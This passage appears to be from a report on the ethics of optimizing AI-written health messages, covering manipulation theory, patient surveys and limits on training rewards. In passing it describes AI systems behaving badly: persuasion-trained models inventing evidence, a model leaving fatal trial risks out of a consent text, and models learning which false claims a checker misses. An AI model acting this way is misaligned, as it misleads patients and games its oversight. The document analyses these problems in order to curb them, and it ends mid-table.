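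Hausman and Welch accept that no persuasion is purely rational, since patients listen to doctors partly because of a kind smile or an air of authority. But they say the persuader's aim still matters, and that trying to convince someone with facts and sound arguments differs from trying to exploit a weakness. Optimized messaging does badly on this test, even if the clinic's staff have good intentions, because the nearest thing a training process has to an aim is its reward, and a reward based on prescription refills is the same whichever method led to the refill.

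### Whether a message is easy to resist

Saghai (2013), in *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, offers a more practical test. An influence preserves freedom of choice only if it leaves the options in place and the person can easily resist it. To resist, the person must be able to notice that what they are about to do conflicts with their goal, and to stop themselves. Saghai calls an influence that undermines these abilities, or makes them hard to use, a prod rather than a nudge. In one of his examples, researchers led people to believe, falsely, that they had loved asparagus as children. The researchers disguised the experiment as a study of food and personality, so participants had no reason to be on guard.

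Stress, tiredness, time pressure and deference to authority all make nudges harder to resist, and many patients have several of these at once. A text message that a healthy volunteer could dismiss may be hard to ignore for someone who was diagnosed that morning and trusts the clinic that sent it.

Wertheimer (2013), in *Should 'nudge' be salvaged?*, points out that if more controlling influences did more for people's health, a policy's effectiveness would conflict with freedom. Optimization makes that conflict likely because it selects whatever works. But a large effect doesn't prove that a message is hard to resist, because a reminder can have a large effect on people who already meant to act and none on anyone else. A service could check by asking patients beforehand whether they want to make the change. If a message changes the behavior of many people who said no, it may have taught them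 something or worn them down, and the service should find out which before sending more.

Saghai doesn't claim that prods are always wrong. He thinks the degree of control matters when a choice helps a person lead a self-determining life, and that public health authorities need no extra justification for interfering with minor choices. Whether to have chemotherapy is clearly the first kind of choice, and whether to get this year's flu shot is probably minor, but whether to take a drug every day for thirty years could be either.

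### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (Brown, 2025) lists several proposed definitions, and each would classify a different kind of prescription refill text as manipulative.

| Manipulation is influence that... | A refill text it would condemn |
|---|---|
| gets a person to make a mistake | "Most patients here refill on time," when most don't |
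| involves trickery | An automated text written to look as if her doctor had typed it |
| bypasses or counters a person's reasons | A picture of a crying child above the refill link |
| applies pressure short of coercion | A daily text saying that the staff are disappointed in her |

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed the account in the first row. It suits health messages because a service can test for mistakes by asking readers what they believe after reading a message. Noggle means it to cover pressure as well as trickery, but it fits pressure less well, because a patient who refills her prescription only to stop the daily texts may understand her situation correctly.

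Brown thinks an influence probably has to be intentional to count as manipulation. A misleading text might then not count if a model chose the wording and nobody at the clinic meant to mislead. But she also says that persuasion can be manipulative if it foreseeably causes a mistake. In the courtroom experiments, models trained only to persuade invented evidence, so a service that trains a model to persuade and never checks patients' beliefs can hardly call the resulting mistakes unforeseeable.

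Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, identifies a kind of manipulation in which a designer relies on people to guide themselves, by reasoning well, toward the designer's ends. For example, an insurer that earns a bonus for refills could send patients only reasons to refill, all of them sound. Each patient might reason well from these reasons, but the insurer would still have chosen the outcome.

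### True statements that mislead

"Halves your risk" is true and gives a reason, so many ethicists would call it persuasion and regard it as respectful. Brown rejects this standard because persuaders choose their reasons to get a particular result, which distorts the overall picture even if every statement is accurate. People who provide information also have to select, but they select what the recipient would find relevant given his or her values, and they can still make a recommendation. Brown calls persuasion "sneaky" when it looks like balanced information.

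One of Brown's examples gives a drug's benefit as a relative figure, a 25% lower risk of a heart attack, and its harm as an absolute one, a 0.1% risk of liver injury. If 200 in 1,000 people like the reader would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug prevents 50 heart attacks for each liver injury it causes. If only 4 in 1,000 would, it prevents one heart attack for each liver injury. She also criticizes screening leaflets that give the total number of cancer deaths, since readers can't work out from that number how much screening would lower their own chance of dying.

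She argues that this is wrong because of how conversation works. Listeners assume that a speaker will mention whatever is relevant, so a doctor who describes only a treatment's advantages implies that it has no drawbacks worth knowing. The purpose of a poster that shames people for drunk driving is at least obvious, whereas a leaflet's calm, scientific style encourages trust that is then exploited.

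One objection is that people already expect health agencies to push healthy behavior, much as they expect a used-car dealer to praise the car. Brown agrees that this would make sneaky persuasion less wrong. But expectations vary, and she thinks it is worse to mislead someone who expects honesty than to be honest with someone who expects spin. Another objection is that an emotional message can make beliefs more accurate by helping people grasp how serious a danger is. Brown accepts that this sometimes happens but says it is hard to write a message that produces the right strength of feeling in everyone. A language model could do better than a poster if it first asked each patient what they believed and aimed to make those beliefs accurate.

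In *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, Inarimori and Maeda (2026) measured how a doctor's omission of information affects decisions about resuscitation. They asked Japanese adults to imagine that their elderly mother was in a coma and unlikely to improve, and to say whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stopped. Resuscitation was declined by 53% of those told only that it might prolong her life slightly, and by 79% of those told only that it might increase her suffering. In a second experiment, everyone read both statements, and 76% declined with one order and 73% with the other, a difference that chance could easily explain.

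The participants imagined making decisions for someone else, so the effect may differ in size for a patient choosing a drug. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer should worry more about what a message omits than about the order of its contents. Inarimori and Maeda would allow a doctor to leave out the small chance of success if mentioning it would mislead families who overestimate it, perhaps because of television dramas. Telling families the actual odds seems better.

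### Judging nudges one at a time

Few of these objections rule out every health nudge, and they are more useful as questions about a particular message. In *Seeking better health care outcomes*, Blumenthal-Barby and Burroughs (2012) take this approach by asking what ethical issues each psychological principle behind health nudges raises. Reminders, social comparisons and defaults need different checks. According to Blackwell's synopsis of her later book on nudging patients, Blumenthal-Barby rejects any "single, simple account" of its ethics and thinks a nudge can be justified partly by how much better off it makes patients. That justification doesn't apply to a refill program that hasn't improved anyone's health.

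In *Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges*, Shang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) searched for papers on the subject and found 23. Autonomy came up in 22 of them, consent and transparency in four, fairness in two and the risk of harm in one. In these papers, support was generally stronger for nudges that prompt people to reflect than for ones that work automatically, such as defaults. Shang and colleagues conclude that health nudges can be ethical if they are open, proportionate, fair and easy to opt out of.

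Those counts measure how often ethicists write about each problem, not how serious it is. Harm came last, although a text message that persuades a woman to keep taking tablets that make her faint does harm her. The review also reports its data inconsistently. It gives the number of American studies as eight in the text and five in the table, and it describes the search as including Chinese publications in the methods but only English ones in the limitations. Most of the reviewed papers are conceptual, and few deal with digital nudges.

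### What changes when a model writes to each person

Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* describes the criticism that nudges are harder than taxes or mandates to place under individual and democratic control. Personalization makes control harder still. Anyone can see a poster and complain about it, but if a model sends a different text to each of 50,000 patients, each patient sees only her own. Most of the texts to university graduates could mention side effects while most of the others don't. Every text could still be accurate, and only someone with the whole log could discover the difference.

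Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, see an advantage in that log because auditors can search a model's messages for patterns in order, emphasis and wording, and then correct them. Doctors frame choices too, but gifts from drug companies and the way insurers pay can influence doctors without leaving a trace. The log helps only if someone independent reads it. *Accountability for large language models in health care* warns that patients may trust a model's confident tone rather than its accuracy. It recommends telling patients when AI shapes the information they get about a treatment, and naming who is responsible if the framing contributes to a bad decision.

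A model can also infer weaknesses that nobody told it about. Late refills, quick replies and messages sent at 3 a.m. may suggest money trouble, loneliness or anxiety. Saghai judges a nudge's resistibility by what an average person could resist. That standard fails here because the system sends each message to the people it works on best, who may be the least able to resist it. The therapy chatbot that gave harmful advice to only 2% of its simulated users would have looked safe by an average-person test.

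The sender may not know why a message works. Suppose a clinic's best-performing refill text for widowers mentions Sunday evening. It may work because they fill their pillboxes then, or because they feel most alone then. The clinic could defend the first explanation to a patient but not the second. It could test them by randomly varying the day, or by asking some recipients how the text made them feel. Without such tests, the clinic can't explain how it is influencing its patients.

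*The Nudge Wars* examines the hope that predictions from large amounts of data will identify nudges that people would approve of. It compares this hope to the debate over whether socialist planners could do without markets, in which critics argued that planners could never gather the knowledge they needed. Message logs have a similar gap, because they record what patients did after a text but almost never whether they were glad to receive it.

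### A reminder for someone who already wants the vaccine

Suppose a woman tells her doctor in September that she wants a flu shot and then forgets. A reminder helps her act on her decision. She can ignore it, and it doesn't need to change her beliefs, so Hausman and Welch's objection barely applies. A service can reasonably test which reminder works best.

Vaccination services usually text everyone, whether or not they want the shot. Suppose that 600 of a clinic's 1,000 patients want it and 400 have decided against it. Text A gets 30 more of the willing patients vaccinated and none of the others. Text B gets 15 more of the willing patients vaccinated and 20 of the unwilling ones. If the clinic judges the texts by total vaccinations, text B does better, with 35 to text A's 30, even though it helps half as many of the patients who wanted the shot.

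Optimization would serve patients if the reward counted only vaccinations of people who had said they wanted the vaccine. The clinic can ask patients at a visit, or treat a flu shot last year as a rough sign that they want one. The messages also have to be true, so a text can say "reserved for you" only if the clinic has reserved a dose for that patient. The clinic should stop sending reminders to patients who say no. It should also count how many patients ask to stop, because people annoyed by a text may ignore the clinic when something more serious comes up.

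### A childhood vaccine that also protects others

The case for persuasion is stronger with childhood vaccines because the parent decides for the child, who is the patient, and other children may be affected. Brown thinks directional messages are easiest to justify in emergencies and when the harm to third parties is large. Harvard Medical School's *Derek Soled, 2018 Beecher Prize Winner, explores the issue* summarizes a similar argument, that doctors considering a nudge should take public health into account.

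How strongly the protection of others justifies a message depends on the vaccine. Measles spreads so easily that a small fall in vaccination can start an outbreak, which puts babies too young for the vaccine at risk. Tetanus doesn't pass from person to person, so a tetanus shot protects only the child who gets it. A service that justified every message by the protection of others would mislead parents about tetanus. Saghai also regards parental freedom as one of the weightier liberties, so he thinks interfering with it needs a stronger justification, though it is not always wrong.

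The harm-to-others argument supports encouraging parents to vaccinate their children, but not deceiving them. Deception is also a poor strategy because a child needs many vaccines over many years, and a parent who discovers a half-truth about one may refuse the rest. A reward based on the next appointment would miss this loss. Optimization would serve the child if the reward covered the whole course of vaccines, excluded children with a medical reason not to have them, and came with a check that parents knew the common side effects and had their questions answered. The message should also say when part of the reason for vaccinating is to protect other people.

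### A drug or screening test where values decide

A preference-sensitive decision has more than one medically reasonable option, and the right one depends on what the patient cares about. Whether to take the stroke drug that helps 1 person in 100 over five years is such a decision if the drug also makes some people dizzy. One patient may fear a stroke most, while another, who lives alone and climbs ladders for a living, may reasonably consider dizziness the greater danger.

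Doctors handle such choices through shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient decide together using the evidence and the patient's preferences. *Choosing how to decide* (Abernethy, 2026) distinguishes a narrow version, where the clinician gives information and respects the patient's choice, from a broad one, where the clinician may also question the patient's reasoning or recommend something. Abernethy would let patients choose which version to use. A clinician who makes a recommendation should base it on the patient's values, give reasons, and make clear that refusing won't affect the patient's care. A clinician who isn't confident about which option fits those values should not recommend one.

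Abernethy has in mind end-of-life decisions made with a clinician who knows the patient well and has time to talk. A texting service usually has neither the familiarity nor the time, so it should start with the narrow version. Even questions meant to clarify a patient's values can steer the patient, as Allen and colleagues acknowledge, because the way a model asks about living longer and living better can suggest how much of one to trade for the other.

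Uptake is the wrong reward for a language model that writes these messages. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients would accept a screening test after a full discussion and 40 would decline.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, among the 60 who would want the test | 60 | 56 |
| Accept, among the 40 who would not | 20 | 2 |
| Total uptake | 80 | 58 |
| Patients whose choice fits what they would want | 80 | 94 |

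A system that maximized uptake would choose message A and get 20 people screened who would have preferred not to be. A clinic can estimate the bottom row by having a proper conversation with a random sample of patients after they respond and counting how many change their minds. Allen and colleagues suggest related measures, such as whether choices match the values patients had stated, whether patients remember the main facts later, and whether they can explain the choice in their own terms. They also warn that a change in how many people accept a treatment doesn't by itself prove that patients were steered, since people who understand their options better may choose differently. Optimization would serve the patient if it raised these measures and the clinic were willing to let uptake fall.

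### Recruiting for a clinical trial

Clinical trials differ from ordinary care because their main purpose is to produce knowledge. A 2026 case study by Rudra and colleagues used a first-in-human cancer trial. Such trials mostly test safety and dosage, so participants may gain little. The researchers had ChatGPT-5 write three consent texts: one with standard instructions, one strictly neutral, and one that subtly nudged people toward enrolling, according to a summary from their university (TU Braunschweig, *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?*, 2026).

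The nudging version emphasized close monitoring, the reversibility of side effects and the value of contributing to science. It left out serious risks that the other two versions mentioned, including bleeding and QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's electrical rhythm that can be fatal. The summary's claim that much can change "without changing a single fact" is true of the sentences but not of what a reader would come to believe. The researchers analyzed the texts rather than readers' decisions, and three texts for one trial can't show how often models leave out risks. The omission is still serious because someone could enroll without knowing about a potentially fatal risk.

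Rudra and colleagues recommend making neutrality the default, banning prompts that promote recruitment, having outsiders review any tuning of the model, keeping records that ethics committees can audit, and specifying which interventions are allowed. Complete neutrality may be impossible, since any text has to emphasize something, but a reviewer can still check each text against the list of risks in the approved consent form, which would have caught both omissions. However, *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* (2023) concludes that neither researchers nor ethics committees are currently well equipped to assess attempts to change patients' preferences about joining trials.

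Researchers have a good reason to want more participants. Chuan and colleagues, whose rewritten answers about clinical trials encouraged participation, note that low enrollment in some groups makes it unclear whether a trial's findings apply to those groups. But higher enrollment benefits future patients, so it can't justify steering the person who takes the risk. *From matching to facilitation* proposes using AI to check appointment times, estimate travel, flag insurance problems and write readable summaries. Optimization would serve the patient if it first rewarded patients' accurate understanding, then rewarded enrollment only among people who had decided to take part and needed help doing so.

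### Who may set the target

In each of these cases, somebody has to decide what the system should maximize. The woman who faints while on her tablets wants to stop fainting. Her Medicare plan gets a better rating if she refills her prescription, and the public health authority wants fewer strokes in the population. A language model can pursue any of these goals in the same friendly tone, and she would have no way to tell which.

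When a decision mainly affects the patient, messages should aim at her considered goal. Payers can reasonably object that everyone shares the cost of a stroke, but they can act on that interest openly, for example by making the tablets free, and patients can see and judge a price. Hausman and Welch's preference for open constraint over hidden steering supports this approach. A payer that instead tunes messages sent in the clinic's name relies on patients' trust in their clinic. Allen and colleagues recommend disclosing commercial relationships, auditing recommendations for bias, and separating developers' financial interests from those of the health institution.

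A health authority has a stronger case for choosing the outcome that messages optimize when a disease is contagious, because the public bears the risk and can hold the authority to account. The public can do that only if it knows what the authority is doing, so the authority could publish the outcome it optimizes, the techniques it allows and a sample of the messages, including those sent to the groups that respond most.

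Official advice can also be wrong or disputed. Brown cites criticism that officials misled the public during the COVID pandemic to encourage cooperation, and that the World Health Organization took two years to say that the virus was airborne. A system trained to raise compliance with outdated advice would have become better at spreading it. If a national agency withdrew its recommendation for a childhood vaccine while the main association of pediatricians kept it, a messaging service that optimized uptake of one side's advice would be choosing for parents without telling them that the two organizations disagree.

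If the evidence strongly favors one side of a dispute, the service can recommend that side, say who disagrees and explain why it isn't persuaded. If the evidence is unsettled, or the disagreement is about values, it should inform people and stop optimizing messages for uptake. When official advice changes, the service should conduct a review before sending more messages, because a model trained under the old recommendation will keep promoting it until someone changes the reward.

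## Surveys and experiments on how people regard being influenced

Many objections to nudging assume that people would mind being nudged if they knew. Researchers have tested this by asking people's permission before nudging them, putting a price on nudges, disclosing them, and interviewing patients and doctors. Most of these studies concern charity, energy bills or hospital conversations, so they are only indirectly relevant to text messages about prescription refills.

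### Nudging people who refused

Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) ran the most direct test, reported in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*. They surveyed 1,518 British citizens online and explained what a nudge is, using the examples of organ donation and charity newsletter schemes that sign people up unless they object. Then they asked whether people consented to being nudged toward a choice that would be good for them, and 437 (29%) said no.

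The researchers then nudged everyone. Each person picked a charity and could give it up to £10 of extra winnings from the survey, with £2 marked as the default. Afterward, the researchers revealed the nudge and told the people who had refused it that they had been nudged anyway. Participants could then change their donations, and they rated four feelings from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | People who refused, compared with people who agreed | Same comparison after matching similar people |
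|---|---|---|
| Donation | £0.41 lower (could be chance) | £0.52 lower (could be chance) |
| Resentment of the nudge | 1.3 points higher | 1.6 points higher |
| Support for the nudge | 0.9 points lower | 1.0 point lower |
| Regret about the donation | 0.2 points higher (could be chance) | 0.6 points higher |
| Happiness | 1.6 points lower | 1.9 points lower |

The experiment doesn't fully support the title's claim that the nudge was effective, because everyone got the default and we can't tell what either group would have given without it. The donation figures are also hard to interpret. Gerver and colleagues report that people who agreed gave £4.50 on average and that 68% of them kept the default. If that 68% had given exactly £2, the rest would have had to average about £9.80, when the maximum was £10. The 68% probably includes people who chose another of the listed amounts.

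The fall in welfare (how well off people feel) is also uncertain. People who refused tended to be less trusting and more right-leaning, and might have disliked any nudge more. The survey's background questions covered politics, trust and altruism but not happiness, so some of the happiness gap may have existed beforehand. It is also annoying to learn that a researcher asked for your permission and then ignored your answer. Gerver and colleagues acknowledge that people chose their own group and say there was no plausible way to randomize consent. But researchers could randomize whether to respect a refusal, which would show how overriding it affects people.

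After the disclosure, only 7% of those who had refused wanted to change their donation, and the average donation stayed the same. Gerver and colleagues suggest that the default may never have changed what people gave and they resented the attempt, or that it may have changed donations but people felt awkward about taking money back from a charity. In health care, people cannot reverse some choices, such as getting a flu shot.

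### What people would pay to get a message or avoid one

Exaggerating on a ten-point scale costs nothing, so economists often ask people to choose between a message and money. Allcott and Kessler (2016), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, did this with home energy reports, which are letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbors' and suggest ways to save. About 10,000 households in New York State received up to four letters over a winter. The last one came with a survey of seven choices, such as

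- four more reports plus a $9 check, or a $10 check
- four more reports plus a $10 check, or a $9 check.

A household that takes the reports in the first choice values them at $1 or more. One that takes the $9 check in the second gives up $1 to avoid the reports, so it values them at −$1 or less. The utility picked one of the seven answers at random and carried it out, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

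J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, summarizes the final results in *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. Households valued a second year of reports at $2.80 on average, and one in five would have paid at least $9. But 34% didn't want the reports even for free. According to Allcott and Kessler's draft, about 6% of those who answered preferred a $1 check to a $10 check plus the reports.

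The researchers used these prices to estimate the program's effect on society as a whole. In simplified form,

W = V − C + B

where V is what recipients would pay for the reports and C is the cost of sending them. B is the benefit to everyone else when households burn less gas, minus the utility's lost profit. A typical evaluation counts the money households save on gas in place of V. That leaves out the cost of insulation, the chilly rooms and the guilt, which came to about $2.10 per household. With these costs included, the second year of reports still made society better off, by $0.77 per household, but leaving them out would have overstated the gain almost fourfold.

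In Allcott and Kessler's model, a nudge that corrects a mistake leaves people better off, while one that works through guilt is like a tax that raises no money. Two nudges that change behavior equally can therefore have opposite effects on welfare. A refill text that shames people could leave them worse off than a plain reminder that raises refills just as much. The survey provides some evidence of this harm, since reminding households that the reports compared them with their neighbors lowered the price they would pay for them by $0.69.

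Judging a message by its effect on behavior can also undervalue it. Barron, Damgaard and Gravert (2022), in *When Do Reminders Work?*, studied pregnant women in South Africa who used a national text-messaging service. Each woman chose between two amounts of phone credit, one of which came with two weeks of daily reminders to take iron tablets. When the amounts were equal, 83% of those who replied chose the reminders. When choosing the reminders meant giving up 5 rand, about 30 euro cents, roughly 40% did so.

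The women already reported taking their tablets on 6.5 days out of 7, and earlier reminders had raised the share reporting perfect adherence by only about 3 percentage points. Barron and colleagues suggest that the women valued not having to keep the tablets in mind. A service that judged the reminders by adherence alone might have canceled something its users liked. Adding health information to the reminders lowered both reported adherence and later demand for more reminders. Only about a quarter of the women invited chose to join the study, so demand could be much lower among patients who never asked for texts.

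The two studies also show how little an opt-out rate reveals.

| | Home energy reports | Iron-tablet study |
|---|---|---|
| People in the program | About 10,000 households | 3,460 women |
| Asked to stop | 16 (0.2%) | 18 (0.5%) |
| Would take the messages for free | 66% of those surveyed | 83% of those who replied |

The energy reports had the lower opt-out rate, although a third of the households surveyed didn't want them. One reason may be that households had to contact the utility to stop the letters, while the women only had to text STOP. A clinic can't tell from a low opt-out rate whether its patients like the texts or just haven't bothered to stop them.

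Sending more messages can also turn a benefit into a loss. *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) models messages to families eligible for WIC, an American nutrition program for mothers and young children. It separates messages that draw attention to the program from messages that push families to take part. In the model, pushing families at high enough intensity lowered household welfare under one of the study's two measures, because the extra participants lost more than the others gained. A field test could turn out differently.

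### Telling people about the nudge

A clinic could tell patients how it is trying to influence them. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 results from 23 publications that compared disclosed and undisclosed nudges. Disclosure made people somewhat more likely to do what the nudge encouraged, and it had no detectable effect on their perceptions, reactions or intentions. The effect on behavior contradicts the philosopher Luc Bovens's 2009 claim that nudges "work best in the dark".

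The increase in behavior from disclosing a nudge may not be real. When Bruns and colleagues looked only at the few studies that also had a group with no nudge, disclosure made no significant difference. Without that group, a study can't show whether the nudge had any effect for disclosure to weaken. For example, if 60% of people keep a default whether or not it is disclosed, but 60% would also have chosen that option with no default, the default had no effect. A University of Pennsylvania review of 87 tests found that disclosure helped in 38% and made no difference in 60%. Explaining how the nudge works was the only kind of disclosure that seemed to help. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, challenges the usual conclusion that disclosure doesn't change a nudge's results.

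Almost none of this research tested anything like a text from a clinic. Defaults account for 88% of the results that Bruns and colleagues pooled, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. Patients can already tell what a refill reminder is for, but they can't see how the service chose the wording. An honest disclosure might read, "We picked this message because people like you refilled more often after getting it." That is much more personal than learning that a £2 donation is a default, so patients might react differently.

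Karinshak, Liu and colleagues also tested disclosure of AI authorship in the GPT-3 vaccine study described earlier, and people liked messages less when a label attributed them to AI. A service that optimizes for ratings therefore has a reason to leave the label off. Scores from raters who don't know the source, such as the two scientists' scores for the exercise coach, may be higher than a labeled message would get. But a message with a lower rating may still change behavior as much. Parents in the Chinese school trial knew that they were using a chatbot, and they still booked more vaccinations than the other parents. A trial that randomly labeled half of a clinic's texts and then counted refills would show whether labels weaken the effect at that clinic.

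### What patients accept from doctors

Schoenborn, Hannum and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 older women in and around Baltimore for *Older women's perspectives on the ethics of persuasion in doctor-patient communication*. They asked whether it is acceptable for doctors to try to persuade patients, using the examples of stopping mammograms and moving out of one's home after several falls. The women disagreed with each other. Supporters pointed to the benefit for the patient's health, and opponents thought the decision belonged to the patient whatever the benefit.

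The women were fairly comfortable with being persuaded by facts and by stories about other patients, and they reacted worst to emotional appeals. Schoenborn told Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Considerations if Doctors Persuade Patients*, that they did not accept guilt trips or scare tactics. They accepted more persuasion when the harm was severe and likely, such as injury from another fall. They also suggested alternatives, including bringing in a relative and offering options beyond yes and no.

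In *The perceived ethical appropriateness of messaging on breast cancer screening cessation*, Altiery De Jesus, Beach and colleagues (2025) surveyed 683 American women aged 65 and over, showing them a message that explained why older women might stop having mammograms. Of these women, 75.9% agreed that it was ethical for doctors to share the message, 10.9% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Women judged versions with a stronger recommendation to stop as less ethical.

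The women disagreed partly because some saw the message as informing them and others saw it as persuading them. The same words can evidently seem like either, so a clinic can't settle the matter by calling its texts informational. The women were also judging a message for patients in general, whereas a woman whose own doctor texts her to stop having mammograms might feel that the clinic was giving up on her.

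### What clinicians think

For *Critical Care Physicians' Perspectives on Nudging in Communication* (2025), Soled, Cummings and colleagues interviewed 54 intensive care doctors at three Boston hospitals. Most had no formal training in nudging. Many considered it a natural part of the job, and one thought it unethical not to nudge. Another called nudging "a little manipulative" and said that a doctor with a view should state it openly.

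Several doctors defended nudging as a way to help families reach their own goals, but some descriptions of it were less reassuring. One pediatric specialist recommended nudging families gently, "making them feel like they are part of the decision", even when the doctor knows what is best. Younger doctors and women tended to worry more about autonomy. These differences are tentative because the groups were small, with six doctors from neonatal units.

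The doctors also disagreed about when to nudge. Some thought nudging was least appropriate when several options are reasonable, while others thought it worked best then. Soled and colleagues turned the interviews into a list of considerations, in which a nudge is more justified when a bad decision would do more harm, but also when the stakes are lower. One doctor's approach, being more explicit as the stakes rise, might resolve this tension. For the stroke drug, a doctor would openly recommend it and give reasons, keeping nudges for minor matters such as the time of an appointment.

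Kusterbeck describes a study by Olive and colleagues that found nudges in 63 of 70 recorded meetings between doctors and families in a pediatric intensive care unit. The most frequent kind emphasized the benefits of following the doctor's recommendation.

Medical students are also divided on persuading patients. For *Medical Students' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Persuasion of Patients by Physicians*, Muckler, Thomas and colleagues (2025) contacted 525 students at the University of Iowa, and 237 responded. The survey defined persuasion as using reasoning to change a patient's mind after the patient has heard a recommendation. Even with persuasion limited to reasoning, only 47.7% agreed with persuading a high-risk patient who had declined a statin. Support rose to 64.1% for persuading a patient who wanted to leave the hospital during treatment for a heart attack. Of the respondents,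 44.7% had seen a doctor try to influence a patient's decision without making clear that they were doing so.

More than half of these future doctors would not endorse openly arguing with the patient who declined a statin, yet patients who have stopped their tablets on purpose still get automatic texts urging them to refill.

Clinicians' judgments can't substitute for patients'. Soled and colleagues cite a study of nudges for a critically ill cancer patient, in which doctors preferred a nudge toward hospice to one toward chemotherapy, while non-clinicians preferred the reverse. A panel of doctors deciding which messages a model could send might approve some that many patients would reject.

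### What approval and silence leave out

Bruns and colleagues cite surveys in which a solid majority of Europeans and Americans support nudges. That support is useful for deciding whether a government may use nudges at all, but it isn't consent to a particular message. In the experiment by Gerver and colleagues, even the people who consented had agreed to nudging in general, before they knew that it would involve a donation. Gerver and colleagues think general consent can be enough, and compare it to agreeing to hypnosis without knowing exactly how it will feel. The comparison works best when the methods covered by the consent are much alike. The Baltimore women accepted facts and rejected scare tactics from the same doctor, so a patient who signs up for reminders has not agreed to frightening ones.

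Complaints and opt-outs also miss people who didn't notice anything wrong. If a message falsely says a dose is "reserved for you," a patient who believes it has no reason to complain.

Asking people how much they would pay for messages doesn't solve this problem. Allcott and Kessler assume that people know how a message affects them, which is plausible for a household that has received energy reports all winter but less so for a patient misled by a text message. She might even pay more for the false claim that a drug "prevents most strokes" than for the accurate figures, because the claim is more comforting.

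A service could get a better answer by telling a random sample of recipients how it chose their message, correcting anything misleading, and then asking whether they were glad to receive it. Gerver and colleagues also asked their questions after the disclosure. The survey would still miss patients who don't respond, including any who have blocked the clinic's number.

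## Limits on training and use

Asking patients can reveal that a message misled them, but only after the harm is done. A service can also set limits beforehand on the data a model learns from, the reward, what the model may write and how staff use it. The law requires only some of these limits.

### Limits on the data

The most useful limit on data is to train only on messages that were assigned at random with recorded probabilities. This keeps a pharmacist's choice of patients from being confused with the effect of the wording. The probabilities can be unequal. A service with four kinds of refill text could give each one at least a 5% chance of going to any patient and still send its favorite to 85% of them. If the favorite's refill rate is truly 2 percentage points higher than the others', sending the others 15% of the time lowers the overall rate by 0.3 points, or 3 refills per 1,000 texts.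 The 5% floor also keeps any patient from counting as more than 20 people in the weighted estimates.

An analyst can check the recorded odds by using them to weight the patients, then comparing the texted and untexted groups' adherence before any texts went out. In the earlier example of a clinic that mostly texted high-risk patients, the correct odds give 60% for both groups. Recording 50% for everyone gives 48% for the texted group and 72% for the untexted group, which shows that the clinic did not choose patients by chance alone.

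Withholding messages from some patients shows whether the texts have any effect, which comparing texts with each other can't do. The benefit may also fade, as it did in the Nudge trial. If a service has 50,000 patients, 60% of whom would refill anyway, withholding texts from 10% of them would let it reliably detect a gain of about 2 percentage points. If the gain is that large, about 100 refills would be lost. Withholding texts from 5% would halve that loss, but the service could then reliably detect only a gain of nearly 3 points or more. Drug recalls and other safety notices should still go to everyone.

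A refill log shows a gap but not the reason for it. The service can offer replies such as "I forgot", "It costs too much", "It makes me feel ill" and "I've decided to stop", and treat only forgetting as a problem for reminders to fix. A reply about side effects should go to a pharmacist. If the patient and her doctor then agree that she should stop, the model should not be penalized. This would keep the model from learning to pester patients whose tablets make them faint.

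Recording patients' reasons takes staff time, and many answers may be missing, since fewer than half of the patients in the Nudge trial's texting groups ever replied. If patients who reply "I've decided to stop" are left out of the count, a model can also raise its score by steering difficult patients toward that reply. The service should settle the list of patients to be counted before sending any messages, and a pharmacist should phone a random sample to check that the recorded reasons are true.

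### Hard limits and penalties

Ordinary optimization maximizes the expected outcome, E[Y], where Y might be 1 for a refill and 0 for none. A limited version is

maximize E[Y] subject to F ≤ f, M ≤ m and P ≤ p

F is the share of messages that contain a false claim, M is the share of readers who misunderstand the main facts afterward, and P is the share of readers who feel pressured. The lowercase letters are upper limits that the service sets before training.

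A penalty works differently. It subtracts a price for each violation:

maximize E[Y − λV]

where V is the number of violations and λ is the price of each. A large enough gain can pay the price. Suppose an accurate text raises refills by 5 points and a false one by 15. With a penalty of 8 points, the false text still wins by 7 to 5. With a penalty of 12, it loses by 3 to 5. The right price depends on how persuasive the false claims can become, and training keeps finding more persuasive ones. In the courtroom experiment, the penalty cut forbidden strategies by more than half but did not eliminate them.

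With a hard limit, the service chooses an acceptable rate of violations instead of a penalty for each one. Training commonly raises λ when the rate is above this ceiling and lowers λ when the rate is below it. Sometimes no persuasive message stays within the limits, and the service has to send its plain reminder. That is a small loss if the plain reminder works nearly as well, as it did in the Nudge trial.

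A ceiling on an average can hide serious harm. Suppose a program sends one text to each of 50,000 patients and up to 1% of the texts may contain a false claim. That allows 500 false texts. A model that can identify the most easily influenced 2% of patients could send all 500 to them, so half of that group would get a false text and the program would still meet the ceiling. The ceilings should therefore apply to each group of patients separately. A checker that blocks individual messages also helps, but a model trained against it will learn which false claims the checker misses. The service should therefore also use a second checker, or human reviewers, that play no part in training.

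Reviewers have to read many messages to verify that the rate of false claims is below the limit. If they read n randomly chosen messages and find no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/n. To show that fewer than 1 message in 1,000 is false, they therefore need to read about 3,000 messages without finding an error, and another 3,000 for each group the service wants to check separately.

### Rewarding only approved routes

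A limit on pressure works only if someone can define and detect it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the incentive to apply pressure. They call parts of the world "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs. Under a path-specific objective, a system earns reward only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

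For refill texts, a service could treat fear and guilt as delicate and approve two other ways to influence patients, making ordering easier and improving understanding. Understanding is also a matter of belief, so the service should approve the second only where it can check the patient's answer against a fact. The gains below are invented and are in percentage points.

| Text | Through easier ordering | Through understanding | Through fear | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
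|---|---|---|---|---|---|
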